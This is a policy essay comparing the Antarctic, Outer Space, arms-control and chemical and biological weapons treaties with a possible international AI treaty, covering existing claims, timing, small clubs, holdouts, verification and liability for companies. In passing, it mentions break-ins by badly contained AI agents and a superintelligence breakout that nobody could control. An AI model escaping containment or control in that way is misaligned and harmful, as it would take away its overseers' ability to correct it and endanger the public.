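Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica between 1904 and 1940, according to The Strategist's *The Moon’s Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024). The claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. Article IV of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty set the dispute aside. No party gave up its claim or recognised anyone else's, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. Britain and Argentina could therefore both sign without conceding anything.

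The claimants lost little when Article IV froze their claims, since none of them was making money from the ice. Governments do not dispute who owns a data centre, but its owners would lose income if they stopped using it. A freeze on AI development would also affect the United States and China differently. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A ban on all new training would preserve that lead, and a cap that left China room to catch up would remove it, so one side or the other would object. Article IV did not have this problem because it preserved everyone's legal position equally.

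Its method could still help with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. A treaty that sent inspectors to chip factories would have to specify who admits them. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which let it take part without other members having to decide whether it is a state. An AI treaty could use a similar term and add that nothing in the treaty affects any party's position on Taiwan.

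### Timing

Governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. It bars states from claiming the Moon, placing nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on other worlds. Quartz reports that Verity Harding, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, recommended the treaty as a model for AI. She argued that its drafters were wise to include only what they could agree on, because this gave the world a legal framework before the Moon landing.

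However, the treaty left gaps. It calls the use of space "the province of all mankind" but does not say whether a company may keep the minerals it mines there, and governments are still arguing about this 59 years later. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that any first set of rules would be partly wrong or become outdated, so a treaty also needs a body that can change them. He added that algorithms, unlike rockets in the 1960s, are already in use everywhere.

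As the environmental talks suggested, states agree more easily while they are unsure who will lose. *Space Resources and the Politics of International Regime Formation* (Rabitz, 2023) compares the negotiations over minerals in Antarctica and on the seabed. Nobody knew whether Antarctica had minerals worth mining, and one observer quoted in the paper expected a discovery to make talks "immeasurably more difficult". On the seabed, governments believed that mining was about to begin, and they fought much harder. That belief was wrong, which suggests that expectations matter more than what anyone can extract.

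By that standard, talks on AI are late, because companies already earn large sums from it and governments expect far more. A treaty on superintelligence would still come before the technology, but the leading companies are already investing in the hope of building it. Nobody knows which company will be ahead in ten years, and that might make the current leader more willing to accept rules that would also bind any company that overtakes it.

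Negotiators in the 1960s could also see which events a space treaty had to come before. The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* notes that the space race had clear milestones, whereas AI development is continuous and has no agreed endpoint. A government that wants to delay an AI treaty can therefore always say there is still time.

### Agreement within a small club

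In 1981 the full members of the Antarctic Treaty, mostly countries with research programmes there, decided to negotiate rules for mining the continent. Countries outside the group objected, and in 1986 the UN General Assembly called on the members to stop until every state could take part. The members continued without the others and adopted a minerals convention in 1988. Nineteen states signed it, but it never entered into force.

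The Strategist says the UN "torpedoed" the convention. Rabitz instead says that Australia, France and other members turned against it because they expected mining to damage the environment. His explanation fits the dates better, since the members finished their text two years after the UN resolution. Criticism at the UN may have made the convention harder to defend, but Australia's refusal was enough to stop it, because it could not in practice take effect without the states that claimed territory.

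The members then moved quickly by diplomatic standards. In 1991 they adopted the Madrid Protocol, which entered into force in 1998 and bans all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban takes up one sentence, whereas the minerals convention had detailed rules on permits, inspections and liability. A ban on the largest training runs would be similarly short, but it would need long definitions because drafters would have to say how inspectors should count computation.

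The United States again chose a small group for the Artemis Accords. According to The Strategist, an American official said that a UN treaty would take too long and that working with countries without space programmes would be unproductive. Russia and China refused to join and are planning their own lunar base. An AI agreement among US allies would similarly risk creating a rival group with its own rules.

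A club of the United States and China would avoid that danger. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, gives another reason to keep sensitive talks small: states are wary of sharing secrets in a body that everyone can join.

Whether such a club would seem legitimate depends on what it did. The Antarctic members were dividing up something that other countries thought belonged to everyone. Two states that limited their own training runs would take nothing from anyone else, so they would hardly need permission. They would need much wider consent if they also told other countries what to build. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would allow only parties to own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that had no part in writing that rule would have good reason to resent it.

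A club also needs a leader. Rabitz thinks agreements are more likely when some state has the power and the will to pursue a common aim, as Australia did with the Madrid Protocol. The United States has the power but opposes "globalist regulation", and China asks for cooperation without proposing limits on itself. Rabitz notes that a state can also lead by acting at home first. For example, the United States could require licences for its largest training runs and challenge China to do the same.

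This theory rests on little evidence, because Rabitz studied only two regimes and counted both as successes. Australia's leadership and uncertainty about minerals were also present when the minerals convention failed, so they do not guarantee an agreement.

### Holdouts, and when one is enough

The damage a holdout can do depends on the problem. Barrett argues in *Why cooperate?* that some global problems, such as climate change, depend on everyone's combined effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. If countries responsible for 90 per cent of emissions cut them to zero, they would solve most of the problem even if the rest did nothing. Other problems, such as eradicating smallpox, depend on whoever does least. Smallpox could have spread again from a single country that had failed to eliminate it, so health workers had to reach every country before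 the World Health Organization could declare it eradicated in 1980.

AI risks can be of either kind, and a calculation shows why. Suppose *n* separate projects are under way and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 - (1 - *p*)^*n*. The table shows what happens if nine out of ten projects stop.

| Chance that each project causes a catastrophe | Total risk with ten projects | Total risk with one left | Share of the risk removed |
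|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 10% |

If nine of ten states stop, they remove most of the risk when each project is only slightly dangerous, but when each is very dangerous, they give up their projects and remain almost as exposed as before. Nobody knows how dangerous each project is, and people who disagree about this will disagree about whether an agreement without every capable state is worth having. The calculation also treats all projects as equally dangerous, although a holdout might be less capable than the states that stopped, or more careless.

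Many AI harms grow with the number of systems in use, including fraud, job losses, data centres' electricity use, and break-ins by badly contained agents. An agreement that covered most developers would reduce these harms roughly in proportion to its coverage.

A single defector could undo everyone else's restraint by building a superintelligence that nobody could control. Publishing a model that helped people make a pandemic virus could do the same, because others could copy the model before anyone withdrew it. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains a danger that already exists. That treaty is still useful even though nine states have nuclear weapons, four of them outside it, because each additional nuclear state would add to the danger.

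Safety research belongs to another of Barrett's classes, problems that one country can solve for everyone. If researchers in one country found a reliable way to control advanced AI and published it, every other country could use it without an agreement. But each developer would still have to apply the method, so one careless developer could undo the benefit.

Holdouts also limit what negotiators can learn from well-managed commons. Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for showing that communities often look after fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without private owners or state control. The lasting arrangements she studied tended to have clear membership, and to punish first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely. A village can forgive someone who takes too much water once. Light first penalties would also suit late incident reports or small breaches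 of a compute limit, but a first serious offence involving superintelligence might leave no chance to respond.

Antarctica had no comparable problem with holdouts, because mining there would be expensive, slow and easy to see. A country could train a dangerous model more discreetly, especially as the amount of computation required falls. Finke expects signatories to press other countries to join, since the danger threatens everyone. Signatories would have the most influence while a holdout still had to buy its chips from them.

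### Verification

The treaties on shared areas are a poor guide to inspection because there was so little to inspect under them. Full members of the Antarctic Treaty may send observers to any station at any time. The Outer Space Treaty opens bases on the Moon to visitors from other parties, but nobody has built one. A research station can let inspectors see nearly everything, but a frontier data centre may hold trade secrets, customers' data and military work.

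Arms control is a better comparison because its inspectors had to work around secrets of that kind. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements and concludes that inspection powers were vital to those that had them. Under the START I treaty, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors kept a permanent watch outside certain missile plants. They could check any vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty, so they could count missiles without knowing everything that happened inside the plants. Inspectors might count chips leaving a factory in much the same way.

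The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting a member that accuses another of cheating request a short-notice inspection, which the accused state cannot refuse. The convention's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A similar power in an AI treaty might also go unused if accusing a rival seemed too provocative, though it could still deter some cheating.

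The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme until 1991, with more than 50,000 staff. Members had exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories since 1987 to build confidence, but other governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Attempts to add inspections ended in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft. It objected that inspectors might expose company secrets and that a country could still cheat in laboratories it did not have to declare.

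A treaty on computation would be closer to the missile treaties, because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories. A treaty on research, which is much harder to detect, would be closer to the biological convention. If a treaty covered both, its parties would have reasonably good evidence about computation but would depend largely on informers to learn about research. Even strong nuclear inspectors have needed informers. They confirmed Iran's secret nuclear work only after an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002.

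The nuclear and chemical inspectorates can report serious breaches to the UN Security Council but cannot impose sanctions. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia vetoed Council action against it. The United States and China also have vetoes, so the Council could never punish either for breaking an AI treaty. Each would have to deter the other by threatening to resume development, which is roughly how the missile treaties worked. Even that failed when relations collapsed over Ukraine and Russia stopped inspections under New START in 2022.

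Governments accept intrusive inspection when they are frightened enough. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for an AI body anywhere near as elaborate as the nuclear agency. It predates the July 2026 break-in, but nothing the United States and China have published since provides for inspectors. Where verification is too hard, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to borrow weaker tools from arms control, such as shared norms, information exchanges and contacts between experts. These can reduce misunderstandings but, as the Soviet case showed, will not expose a government determined to cheat.

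### Private companies

Treaties bind states, not companies, and space lawyers dealt with this problem early. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let companies operate there. Under the compromise in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, each state must authorise and supervise its companies' activities in space, and is internationally responsible for them. A 1972 convention added that a state must pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was careless. A Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

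A similar rule for AI would have given Australia a much stronger case after the break-in at its Medicare portal. Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States without showing that American officials had failed to supervise OpenAI. But states accepted responsibility for companies in space when governments carried out nearly every launch, so they took on little extra liability. AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users, and few governments would agree to pay for every accident. They might accept liability limited to serious damage by frontier systems, and require the companies to insure against it.

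Chesterman proposes a more modest rule, that people should always be able to trace an AI system's actions to a person or company present in at least one state. Such a rule might have shortened the week of uncertainty after the attack on Hugging Face, though it would not prevent an accident.

He doubts that the AI industry could restrain itself. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar and agreed to postpone the most dangerous genetic experiments. Nearly all worked for public institutions, and most of the leading researchers could attend one meeting. AI developers are more numerous and compete for money. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to share his doubt, since they asked the US government for help.

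The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can regulate private companies, which own most chemical plants. Each member must set up a national authority to apply the rules at home, and international inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military ones. Companies tolerated this because they earned very little from nerve gas and could keep selling everything else. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the product its developers most want to build, so governments should expect far more resistance.

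### The obstacles compared

| Obstacle | Past case | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing claims | Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the 1959 treaty set the claims aside | Not in that form. States do not dispute who owns a data centre, although Taiwan's status would need a similar formula |
| Timing | The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came before anyone could use the Moon | Fully. AI already earns large sums, and governments expect much more |
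| A small club | Outsiders objected to the Antarctic minerals convention of 1988, and members then abandoned it | Partly. Two states can limit themselves without permission but need consent to bind others |
| Holdouts | Four nuclear-armed states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which still works in part | Fully where one defector could cause a catastrophe, partly where harms add up |
| Verification | Inspectors could count missiles, but the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden | Partly. Inspectors can count chips but would struggle to find forbidden research |
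| Private actors | The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies | Partly. The legal model exists, but accepting it would cost much more now |
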